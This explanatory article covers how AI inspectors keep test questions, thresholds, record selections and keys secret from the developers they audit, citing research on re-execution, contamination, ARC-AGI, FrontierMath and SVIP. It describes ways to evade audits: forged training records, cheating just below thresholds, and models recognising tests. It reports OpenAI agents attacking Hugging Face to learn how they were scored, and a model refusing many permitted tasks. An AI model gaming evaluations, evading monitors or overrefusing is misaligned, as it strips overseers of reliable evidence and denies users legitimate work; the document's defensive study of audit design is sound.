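# Keeping an inspector's tests secret from the AI developer being inspected

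## What an AI inspector checks and what it needs to hide

In AI verification, an outside party checks what a developer claims about the AI models it trains and runs. A regulator may want to know whether a model learned from forbidden material, whether the developer trained it in the way it reported, or how well the model performs at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. The inspector (also called a verifier, auditor or evaluator in research papers) needs access to things that the developer guards, above all the model itself and its training data. The inspector also has information to guard. A school exam measures little once the candidates have the questions, and many checks on AI fail in the same way. A test secret is anything an inspector must hide for a check to keep working.

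*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early framework for such inspections. It treats the developer as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Keeping tests secret matters a great deal against such a developer, because knowing the test would let it break the rule without being caught.

### A declared training run under inspection

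Suppose a developer has trained a language model and declares the run to an inspector. The rules ban training on certain kinds of text, such as working code for cyberattacks, and cap the model's score on a test of hacking skill. Shavit lists training data and test performance among the properties an inspector could establish by monitoring training, along with the run's total computing power and settings.

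The model consists of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights, feeds in the training data a batch at a time and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. During large runs, developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the full record of the data, settings and series of checkpoints a training transcript. In the inspection imagined here, the developer first hands over only a commitment to that record, a short cryptographic value that keeps the record hidden but lets the inspector detect later changes to it.

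The inspector then searches the declared data for the banned texts. This search is worthless if the developer declared a clean dataset but trained on something else, so the inspector must also check that the declared data produced the weights. Choi and colleagues reject repeating the whole training run because a government that did this often would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. Small variations in the hardware would also keep the final weights from matching exactly. But a few dozen steps from a given checkpoint, with a given sequence of batches, come out nearly the same each time. The inspector can therefore repeat a handful of these short segments and compare the results with the developer's, a method called re-execution.

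Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested it on small networks, with segments of 50 steps, of which the inspector repeats ten. Let w be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, w′ the weights that the developer recorded at its end, and ŵ the weights that the inspector reaches by repeating it. The error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

or in words, the gap between the two end points as a share of the distance that the weights should have moved. An honest segment gives an error near zero. A forger who skips the work and records the same checkpoint at both ends gets an error of exactly 1. Somewhere in between lies the threshold, the value at which a measured quantity turns a pass into a fail. Nguyen and colleagues derive theirs from the inspector's own honest run plus a margin, and on an image-recognition network, where the hardware noise was worst, it came out anywhere from 0.05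 to 0.84. A tight threshold rejects more honest developers and a loose one passes more forgeries.

The networks in those experiments had at most 500,000 weights, and the forgers did not adapt their methods to the check. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) used language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, which is closer to real conditions. Its system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and replays a step only occasionally. On a 2-billion-weight run, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use.

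Another check takes less computation because it doesn't repeat any training. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on. They score a text by subtracting the model's prediction error on it from the model's average error on texts it did not train on. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models (two families of small language models), the average score for a stretch of training data was highest at the checkpoint directly after it, which gives the inspector a way to spot checkpoints that the developer made up. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are heuristics. Any check that takes much less computation than full retraining will almost certainly miss a declaration that is false about only a few items, so a developer that trained on a small number of banned texts might well go undetected.

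So the inspector tests the finished model too. It asks questions from a held-out test set, which was kept out of the training data so that a right answer is evidence of ability rather than memory. It may also use a probe, a measurement of the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). The inspector then uses a scoring rule to convert the results into a score, and compares that score with a second threshold to reach a verdict.

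*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends combining a check of the declared inputs, proof that those inputs produced the model, and an evaluation of the model. These steps would not reveal a run that the developer never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared runs as a separate problem, which requires accounting for chips and data centres, and cautions that many verification technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The inspection described here combines proposals and small experiments, and nobody yet carries it out routinely.

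### The inspector's secrets

Seven kinds of test secret appear in this inspection.

| Test secret | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Datasets the inspector looks for | Delete or reword the listed items and train on equivalent material that is not on the list |
| Test questions | Train the model on these questions, so that it gives whatever answers the inspector hopes to see |
| Probes | Adjust the model until the reading looks harmless, without changing the behaviour behind it |
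| Scoring rules | Improve the one quantity that counts and neglect the rest |
| Which records the inspector will pick | Do honest work on those records and fake the others |
| Thresholds | Cheat by just less than the amount that triggers a fail |
| Keys | Read encrypted tests, or sign false records that look genuine |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven, and is most concrete for the choice of records and for thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the inspector reveals its ten segments gradually during training, a developer who has seen all ten can fake the rest of the run without risk. In one of their forged runs, the inspector happened to draw the segment in which the forger had stopped training. The run still passed, because the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine and its error was 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65. This forger passed by luck, but one who knew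 the threshold could have aimed to stay below it.

The inspector needs to hide its keys because some of its tools have to run on the developer's premises. Liu and Sharma place a disguised signing program on the developer's computers and assume, as an engineering matter, that the developer can neither copy the program's code nor imitate it. If that assumption failed, a false record could carry a valid signature.

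The case for hiding scoring rules rests on argument and analogy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier whose owner knows that the evaluator will count only the share of true cases it catches. The owner can raise that share by letting every other measure get worse. A spam filter that flags every message, for example, catches all the spam. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the US federal emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The test procedure was public, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest, only as a reasonable hypothesis, that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without knowing the procedure in such detail. Harack and colleagues similarly worry that a developer who reads an inspection program can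 submit something that passes it but defeats its purpose.

Test questions can also need protection even when cheating isn't a concern. For example, a set that measures skill at cyberattacks may contain information that is harmful no matter who has it.

Not every design hides all seven. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one party carries out for another, the model's owner publishes the whole task, including the boundary between pass and fail. The trainer cannot know in advance which parts of the run a committee will replay, because the random draw comes after the trainer has committed to its records. Harack and colleagues favour a related split, in which anyone can scrutinise the inspection machinery but at least some of the test content stays private. The secrets also differ in how long they have to last. The choice of records only has to stay secret until the records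 are fixed, whereas a test question has to stay hidden for as long as the inspector means to reuse it.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict between the two sides' secrets into set notation, with M for the model owner (the developer) and E for the evaluator (the inspector). Each side has three sets:

- I_M and I_E are what each side knows. The two may overlap.
- P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E are the private sets, the part of its knowledge that each side wants to keep from the other. At the outset the other side does not have it, so P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅.
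- R_E ⊂ I_M and R_M ⊂ I_E are the required sets, what each side may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead.

A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, and it is mutual if both hold. In the one-sided case P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, the evaluator requires something that the model owner wants to keep private, since R_E is by definition part of what the owner knows. The paper swaps the parties when it explains this case in words, describing a model owner who wishes to know something that the evaluator would like to keep private. That description fits P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅. "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances, for instance that a dataset is authentic.

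In the opening inspection, P_M ∩ R_E contains the training data the inspector searches, the checkpoints and batches it uses for re-execution, and the activations it probes. The inspector needs all of these, but the developer has commercial reasons to protect them and often legal reasons to protect the data. Choi and colleagues set this conflict aside by assuming that the inspector may see everything and that the developer trusts it to keep the material safe.

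The other intersection, between R_M and P_E, arises from the developer's need to check the inspector's conduct. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the developer needs assurance that the inspector stays within the agreed bounds and handles the model securely. It has no obvious need to read the inspector's questions or list of banned texts, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the inspection, which exposes the questions. The developer has good reason to want this assurance, because an inspector could misuse a secret test. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspecting state using one to find out whether a rival's model can recognise a particular military camouflage pattern. If the inspector could show that its test keeps to the rules without revealing the test, R_M would no longer overlap with P_E. That is roughly the purpose of protected hardware (an enclave) and cryptographic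 protocols.

The notation doesn't account for time, which matters in re-execution. The developer must eventually learn which segments the inspector has picked, because it has to hand them over. The selection therefore belongs to both P_E and R_M until the developer commits to its records, and only to R_M afterwards. The inspector can resolve the conflict for this secret by revealing the selection only after the developer has committed. This doesn't work for the list of banned texts or the test questions if the inspector wants to use them on the next developer.

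Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for private or verifiable audits protect the model owner but barely address the evaluator's privacy. Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that the developer hosts, and they have little assurance beyond the developer's word that nobody logs their questions.

### Who or what receives a leak

A test secret can reach three recipients on the developer's side, and the remedies differ. The first is the developer's staff. An engineer who learns the threshold or the list of banned texts can plan around it, and a manager can choose which version of a model to show the inspector. Both acts are deliberate, so penalties and contracts can help deter them.

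Another is the training pipeline, the largely automatic system that gathers text and trains the next model on it. If test questions end up in stored logs or on a public web page, the pipeline may collect them. The presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data is called contamination. The next model then scores well on questions it was trained on, though nobody at the company intended to cheat and perhaps nobody knows it happened.

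The last is the model itself, which might recognise from the wording or setting of a question that it is being tested, and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. The closest comparison is the Volkswagen car, which recognised its test from sensor readings. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would hardly need to build in a way to detect tests, since it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. Hiding the questions from the company does not stop a model from recognising tests on its own, so that problem has to be addressed by designing realistic tests. The methods in the following sections mainly protect against leaks to staff and to the training pipeline.

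## How inspectors' tests become known to developers

Inspectors usually question a commercial AI model through the developer's API, an interface that takes text from a customer's program and returns the model's answer. Encryption hides the text as it crosses the internet, but the developer's servers decrypt it so that the model can read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator with secret questions can't simply use the API, because the model's owner would receive every question in plain text.

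The inspector keeps the answer key and the scoring rule, but the developer sees the questions, which account sent them and when. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that regulators typically declare their audits or run them in ways that companies easily detect. The questions can be exposed this way without anyone at the company doing anything wrong, and the harm depends on what happens to them afterwards.

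### ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designed its current testing policy around this exposure. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and divides the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which the foundation uses for a competition. It tests commercial models on a third set, which it calls semi-private because the puzzles have to be sent to outside companies' servers and ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, describes the fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

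ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the questions or the answers. It also releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, so that the most important results come from new puzzles. It turns down many requests for tests, partly to limit how often it sends out the puzzles, and switches off web search because a model's searches could put the puzzles on the web. It does not let companies use the tests for repeated rounds of improvement, which would leak information about the tests through the scores.

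The foundation also checks the scores for evidence of leaks. Companies can train on the public puzzles, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between a model's public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. This reasoning suits ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier and public scores are normally higher. In ARC-AGI-3, the public puzzles are harder and ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher, so a leak of the semi-private set would widen the gap. A small leak could also go unnoticed, because when ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a difference between the two scores of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

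### Logs and zero data retention

Companies log API traffic for reasons such as tracing faults and catching misuse, and the logs can include both the inspector's questions and the model's answers. Debugging exposes the questions further. ARC Prize reports that timeouts and failed retries sometimes prevent it from completing a test, especially at settings that let the model reason for longer, and each retry sends the puzzle again. An inspector who asks the developer what went wrong may have to show the developer's engineers the question that failed.

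Zero data retention is the usual safeguard. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, that its staff cannot review them, and that it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. The exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting. Automated safety systems still examine every request.

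An inspector can't check this promise from outside, because the API returns the same answer whether or not a server has saved a copy of the question. Proving that no copy exists would mean searching the developer's logs, backups and monitoring tools after every test, and developers have little reason to allow that much access. The inspector could examine later models for signs of training on the questions, but by then the test would have lost its value, and the examination would not reveal that an employee had only read them. Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and zero-logging arrangements have long kept outside test questions confidential, but they object that such arrangements depend on trust and might not prevent an accident. Many of them work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software they propose as a remedy, so they have an interest in finding the existing safeguards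 inadequate. But ARC Prize, which relies on those safeguards, concedes the same weakness.

Developers can also stop offering zero retention. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, which checking each exchange on its own would miss. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 under this rule because it would have had to hand over its secret puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives semi-private scores for another Anthropic model, which the rule does not cover.

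By November 2026 the rule applied to six models, listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Prompts that become part of a safety investigation can be kept for longer than 30 days, and an inspector's questions about weapons or hacking might trigger one. Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models, but only "for their own internal business applications", which may not include an outside inspection.

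Both companies are developing systems that would store the text out of their own staff's reach. OpenAI's system would keep it on the customer's infrastructure, or keep it encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI would see only the category and severity of any misuse that automated checks found. Anthropic's system would let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. Either system would help an inspector, because the developer's staff would no longer have a readable archive of test questions. But the model would still have to process the questions in plain text.

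Under OpenAI's design, the alerts could also show the company what the inspector was testing, since a set of hacking questions would probably trigger many of them. Safeguards of this kind can be very sensitive. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

### Meta's ad library in Japan

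A case from online advertising shows what a company can do once it knows what an inspector is likely to ask. It comes from a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents, published at the end of 2025 and republished by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Facebook and Instagram were carrying many scam ads in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. The company estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Japanese regulators were monitoring scam ads by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads. Meta's staff knew this, and one of them called the searches a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

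Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Ad Library users in Japan searched for most. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

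Meta disputes that any of this was misleading. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removes these ads from its systems, not just from search results, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. He also said that user reports of scams had halved over the past year. The clean-up did remove some fraud, but Stone's inference from the library to the whole platform holds only if the search results are a fair sample of the ads. Once Meta was cleaning up the results for popular search terms, those results no longer showed how common scams were under other terms.

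Godinot and colleagues cite the case as an example of a manipulated audit and write that Meta monitored the terms that the regulators used. Reuters gives a slightly different account, in which Meta staff tracked the most popular searches among Japanese users in general and believed that regulators were seeing the same results. If so, the regulators would have needed search terms that Meta did not expect, and searching anonymously would not have been enough.

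### Test code, funding and staff

Some inspectors need to run their own program alongside the model, for example to measure its activations. The developer will want to read the program first, because it could copy the weights or send data out. Reading it may reveal the scoring rule, the threshold and the format of the questions, even if the questions themselves are in a separate file. The developer can learn these details through the normal approval procedure, without any bad intent. A confidentiality agreement can restrict who reads the code, but those readers still learn the method. The enclave system that Trask and colleagues piloted runs code only after both sides approve it, but lets each side hide passages that use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

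A developer that pays for a test may get to see it. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more open with them.

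The main limit on OpenAI's use of the problems was only a verbal agreement not to train on them, as Epoch AI acknowledged in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The comment described the holdout as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but under the terms Epoch AI later set out, OpenAI receives the holdout problems without their solutions. A developer with the problems could hire mathematicians to solve them, or train its model on similar ones. The holdout can still help Epoch AI detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50 problems. Epoch AI does not claim in its account that OpenAI trained on any of them.

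Epoch AI overhauled FrontierMath in June 2026. It now has 338 problems, twelve of them public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. ARC Prize also accepts money and free API use from AI companies, but gives sponsors no access to its private or semi-private puzzles.

The people who write and check a test also know what is in it. ARC Prize had between two and ten members of the public attempt each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to show that people could solve them. Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could get the true answers to its control questions (used to detect altered answers) from crowd workers or from the company's own public API. Using crowd workers shows the questions to more outsiders, and using the API shows them to the company under inspection. Staff or contractors can leak questions deliberately, such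 as by selling them, or carelessly, such as by pasting them into a chatbot.

Inspectors limit this risk mainly by restricting access and setting rules on conflicts of interest. ARC Prize requires its staff and board members to disclose shares in AI companies, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs there, and excludes anyone with such an interest from decisions about testing that company. These rules make favouritism less likely, but someone who takes a job at a developer may still remember the questions.

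### Published and stolen tests

An inspector or researcher may publish a test so that others can check it or use it. Training pipelines can then collect the questions from the web. The main defence is to publish only a sample, as Epoch AI does with its twelve problems.

A published procedure can also help a company cheat, as it probably did in the Volkswagen case. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that Volkswagen had installed software to get around emissions standards in four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. California's air-quality regulator, CARB, announced the notice in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software switched the emissions controls fully on only during the official test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted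 level, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Measurements outside the official test exposed Volkswagen's deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had cars tested on the road and found that a Volkswagen Passat emitted five to 20 times the legal limit, while a BMW on average met it. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the ICCT as saying that this inconsistency was a major reason it contacted the regulators. The group had found high emissions from cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones; it had not set out to catch Volkswagen.

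Unlike the other channels, theft is always deliberate, although the thief need not work for the developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test scored them. A confidentiality agreement does little to stop an intruder, so the inspector has to rely on ordinary computer security, such as keeping few copies of the test and storing the answer key and scoring program where the system under test cannot reach them.

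### Measurements of contamination

Researchers have measured the effect of leaked questions mostly on published mathematics tests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models, now several generations old, for signs that they had trained on two such collections, GSM8K and MATH. Each collection has a training split, which developers may use to improve their models, and a test split, which they should leave alone. Since developers often don't disclose their training data, Xu and colleagues looked for evidence of memorisation. They had ChatGPT reword the problems, gave each model the opening of a text, and checked whether it predicted the next few tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. A model that has memorised a problem should do better on the original wording. The measure is the relative drop

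δ = (M_original − M_reworded) / M_original × 100%

where M is the share of correct predictions. In their worked example, a model predicts 38.47 percent of the original sequences and 21.52 percent of the reworded ones, which gives a drop of 44.06 percent. They then subtract the drop on the test split from the drop on the training split. A large positive result suggests that the model trained on the training split, and a clearly negative one points to the test split.

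About half the models appeared to have used the training splits. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the models, which could give the impression that half had seen the test questions. Xu and colleagues caution that their measure does not imply cheating. The evidence on test questions is weaker. One model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted every sampled sequence in 223 GSM8K training problems and 67 MATH training problems, but in only 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. The comparison between splits can also fail to distinguish a model that trained on both from one that trained on neither.

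Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by contaminating their own models. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million weights) from scratch, mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test split into the training text. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the gains disappeared at every level of contamination, which suggests that the models had memorised the text rather than become better at mathematics.

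The test made up a large share of the training text in these experiments. The test split contains about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 percent of its training text. Questions that leaked from a single inspection would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. Their effect on such a model is hard to predict. For a given number of copies, the larger models in the experiment benefited more, but training on additional fresh text diluted the effect, and companies commonly train on much more text per weight than Schaeffer and colleagues did in their main experiment.

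Training on even a single copy of the test split made the models much better at predicting its text, so an inspector who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word might detect a leak before it affects the score. Many commercial APIs don't provide these probabilities. Another check is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 40, to the level of uncontaminated models.

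### Accident or intent

Contamination raised the scores in these experiments, but a developer under inspection doesn't always want a high score. The inspection described earlier, for example, involves a cap on hacking skill. If the questions and their correct solutions got into the training data by accident, the model would tend to score higher, and a developer that had kept to the rules might fail. To get a score below the cap dishonestly, a developer would have to train the model to refuse the questions or answer them wrongly. On a test where a high score is good, such as one that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, accidental and deliberate contamination could both help the developer.

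The score therefore can't show whether anyone meant to cheat. In the Meta case, the evidence of intent came from staff messages. In the Volkswagen case, it came from software that switched off the emissions controls after a test, which had no innocent explanation. An inspector of AI training would need similar evidence from the developer's data records, such as a file of test questions with altered answers, or many reworded versions of the same question.

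The number of copies of a test can also be a clue to whether someone trained a model on it deliberately. Copies of a published test spread across the web, so a training pipeline could collect many of them by accident. A secret test that the inspector has run only once or twice should leave few copies to collect. If a model does very well on that test and much worse on a reworded version, someone may have trained it on the questions repeatedly.

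## When keeping a test secret helps and when publishing it works better

A leaked question helps a developer with that one question, but a developer that learns which answers the inspector would find believable can pass the whole inspection without changing the product it sells. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove this for audits of unfair treatment in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. In their setting, the developer runs a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loan approvals, and the law forbids it to discriminate between two groups. The inspector sends a batch of cases and examines the answers to judge whether they are fair, meaning that both groups get a "yes" equally often, and honest, meaning that they come from the same model that ordinary users get.

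The inspector can check fairness by counting. It can't observe honesty directly, so it relies on what it already knows about the task. For example, a bank would be unlikely to use a model that turned away nearly every creditworthy applicant. Let F be the set of fair models and H_a the set of models the inspector finds plausible. The developer passes if the model it shows the inspector is in both sets.

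Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that a developer who knows H_a can always pass. The developer knows F because the fairness rule is public, and it knows H_a by assumption, so it can work out which models belong to both sets. If there is at least one, the developer can answer the inspector's questions exactly as that model would. The proof doesn't depend on the model that users get, which can be as unfair as before.

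The theorem depends on the two sets having a model in common. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume this because, if no plausible model were fair, the inspector could declare the developer unfair without asking anything. They also assume that the developer's real model is plausible, so that an honest developer never looks like a liar, although the proof doesn't use this assumption. Their setting also favours the developer, which recognises the inspector's questions, receives them all before answering any, and can give whatever answers it likes. The theorem wouldn't apply to an inspector who could hide its questions among those of ordinary users, because the developer could no longer answer the inspector differently.

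Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend that the inspector use a private dataset of cases with known correct answers to judge whether a model is plausible. A model counts as plausible if its error on those cases is below a threshold τ. A developer that hasn't seen the dataset can still take its real model's answers and change as few as possible until they look fair. Whether the inspector notices depends on δ, the distance between the inspector's correct answers and the nearest fair set of answers. The inspector always catches the developer if δ equals τ and never does if δ is zero, because in that case making the answers fair only brings them closer to the inspector's.

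A private dataset also left room for cheating in the experiments, which simulated audits of models trained on US census records and photographs of celebrities. Developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Asking more questions, up to 5,000, prevented this cheating in only one of the four cases, detecting whether a person was smiling. Trained models differ little on such an easy task, so the inspector could set a strict threshold. In the other three cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the inspector asked.

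### A secret threshold

Hiding a threshold can make it harder for a developer to cheat just below it. Suppose an inspector repeats a training run and measures how far the developer's record deviates from the repeat. Honest records deviate a little because of hardware noise, and these deviations follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The inspector fails any record whose deviation is above 4. Only about 0.003 percent of honest records fail, but a developer that knows the threshold can submit false records that deviate by 3.9 every time and never fail.

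Now suppose that the inspector draws the threshold at random from the range 3 to 5, with every value equally likely, and keeps it secret. A deviation of 3.9 fails whenever the threshold is below 3.9, which happens 45 percent of the time. Honest developers pay for this with more false alarms. If Φ(t) is the probability that an honest deviation is below t, their chance of failing is the average over the range:

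½ ∫₃⁵ (1 − Φ(t)) dt ≈ 0.00019

This is 0.019 percent, about six times the old rate, because the low thresholds add many more false alarms than the high ones remove.

Part of the improvement comes from the inspector having become stricter, so it helps to compare tests with the same rate of false alarms. An inspector willing to fail 0.019 percent of honest records could instead publish a threshold of about 3.55. A developer could then cheat by 3.5 without risk, but would get caught a quarter of the time under the secret threshold. To avoid all risk under the secret threshold, the developer has to stay below 3. A published threshold of 3 would enforce the same limit, but it would fail 0.135 percent of honest records, seven times as many.

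The secret threshold works less well than a published one against a developer willing to risk being caught. A deviation of 4.5 always fails a published threshold of 3.55, but has a one-in-four chance of passing the secret one. Secrecy therefore works best against developers that badly want to avoid being caught, such as Shavit's covert adversary, which cheats only if it can still appear compliant.

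Repeated cheating is also less likely to succeed if the inspector draws a new threshold for each inspection. A developer that cheats by 3.9 in each of five inspections then has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. If the inspector keeps the same threshold throughout, the chance is 55 percent, and repeated verdicts may help the developer work out where the threshold lies.

### Public methods and secret keys

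In this example the developer can know everything about the test except one random number. Cryptographers have long preferred that arrangement. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even after the enemy has captured the equipment, as long as the key stays secret. The advice now known as Kerckhoffs's principle is to publish the method and hide only a key that is easy to replace. Many people have to know a method to use it, and changing it after a leak is slow. Publishing it also lets outsiders look for faults.

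Some test secrets suit this principle better than others. The inspector can replace a random threshold or a random choice of records with almost no effort. New test questions take work to write. A list of banned texts is even harder to replace, because the rule is about those particular texts and the inspector can't swap them for others.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a check of AI models that relies on a replaceable secret. It is meant for customers who can't run a large open model themselves and rent computing power from a small provider, which can save money by quietly running a smaller model. Sending the provider questions from well-known benchmarks is a weak check, because the provider can recognise them and use the right model only for those.

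With SVIP, the provider instead sends evidence with every answer. It compresses the model's hidden states (some of its internal activations) into a short vector z and sends z to the customer along with the text. A small network on the customer's computer makes a prediction from z, and the customer compares this prediction with a label calculated from the prompt. The platform that connects customers with providers has trained the networks so that the prediction and label match only if z came from the agreed model.

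Without a secret, this check is nearly useless against a provider determined to cheat. The provider can calculate the label itself, then search for a vector that leads to the right prediction, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time.

To prevent it, the platform gives the customer a secret s, a string of 48 bits. The label becomes y(x, s), which depends on both the prompt x and the secret. The provider never receives s itself. It receives an embedding of s, a list of numbers that the platform computes from the secret, and has to combine this with the hidden states before compressing them. The customer accepts the answer if

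‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ ≤ η

where f(z) is the prediction and η is a threshold, set so that about 5 percent of honest answers fail. A provider that doesn't know s can't calculate the label it would have to match, even if it knows how the check works. SVIP follows Kerckhoffs's principle only in part, though, because the platform also keeps the network that computes the embeddings to itself.

Sun and colleagues tested the check on five models with 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. On a single prompt, it wrongly flagged between 3 and 4.4 percent of honest answers and passed fewer than 3 percent of answers from smaller substitute models. They calculate that a customer who combines the results of 30 prompts will almost never reach the wrong conclusion.

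A secret becomes less effective the more it is used. A provider that has handled enough prompts under one secret can train an adapter, a small network that makes the cheap model's hidden states resemble those of the expensive one. This attack succeeded less than half the time against Llama-2-13B with up to 400 prompts, and against Llama-3.1-70B with up to 600 to 800, depending on the substitute. Sun and colleagues therefore have the platform issue a new secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

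A provider can also pose as a customer, collect many secrets and their embeddings, and learn to recover a secret from its embedding. To guard against this, the platform limits how often anyone can get a new secret and eventually retrains the whole system, which takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU. Sun and colleagues propose retraining after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million prompts.

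That seems too late. They chose the limit because the attack's success rate was still below 50 percent, but with 200,000 pairs it already recovered 12 to 40 percent of secrets, depending on the model. With 50,000 pairs it recovered less than 3 percent. Retraining at 50,000 pairs would still allow 20 to 30 million prompts and costs so little that there is no good reason to wait. A larger obstacle for an inspector is that SVIP is designed for models with public weights, which rules out most leading commercial models.

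### When an announced test secures more

So far, secrecy has caused honest developers only a few false alarms, but it can also weaken their incentive to comply. The economist Edward Lazear studied this problem in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), where he examined when schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover and when police should reveal where they are checking for speeding.

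Suppose a developer must meet ten requirements, the inspector has time to check only one, and the fine for a breach is 100. If the inspector chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, ignoring any one requirement carries an expected fine of 10. The developer meets all ten if each costs 5 to meet, but none if each costs 20, since full compliance would cost 200 and the most it can be fined is 100.

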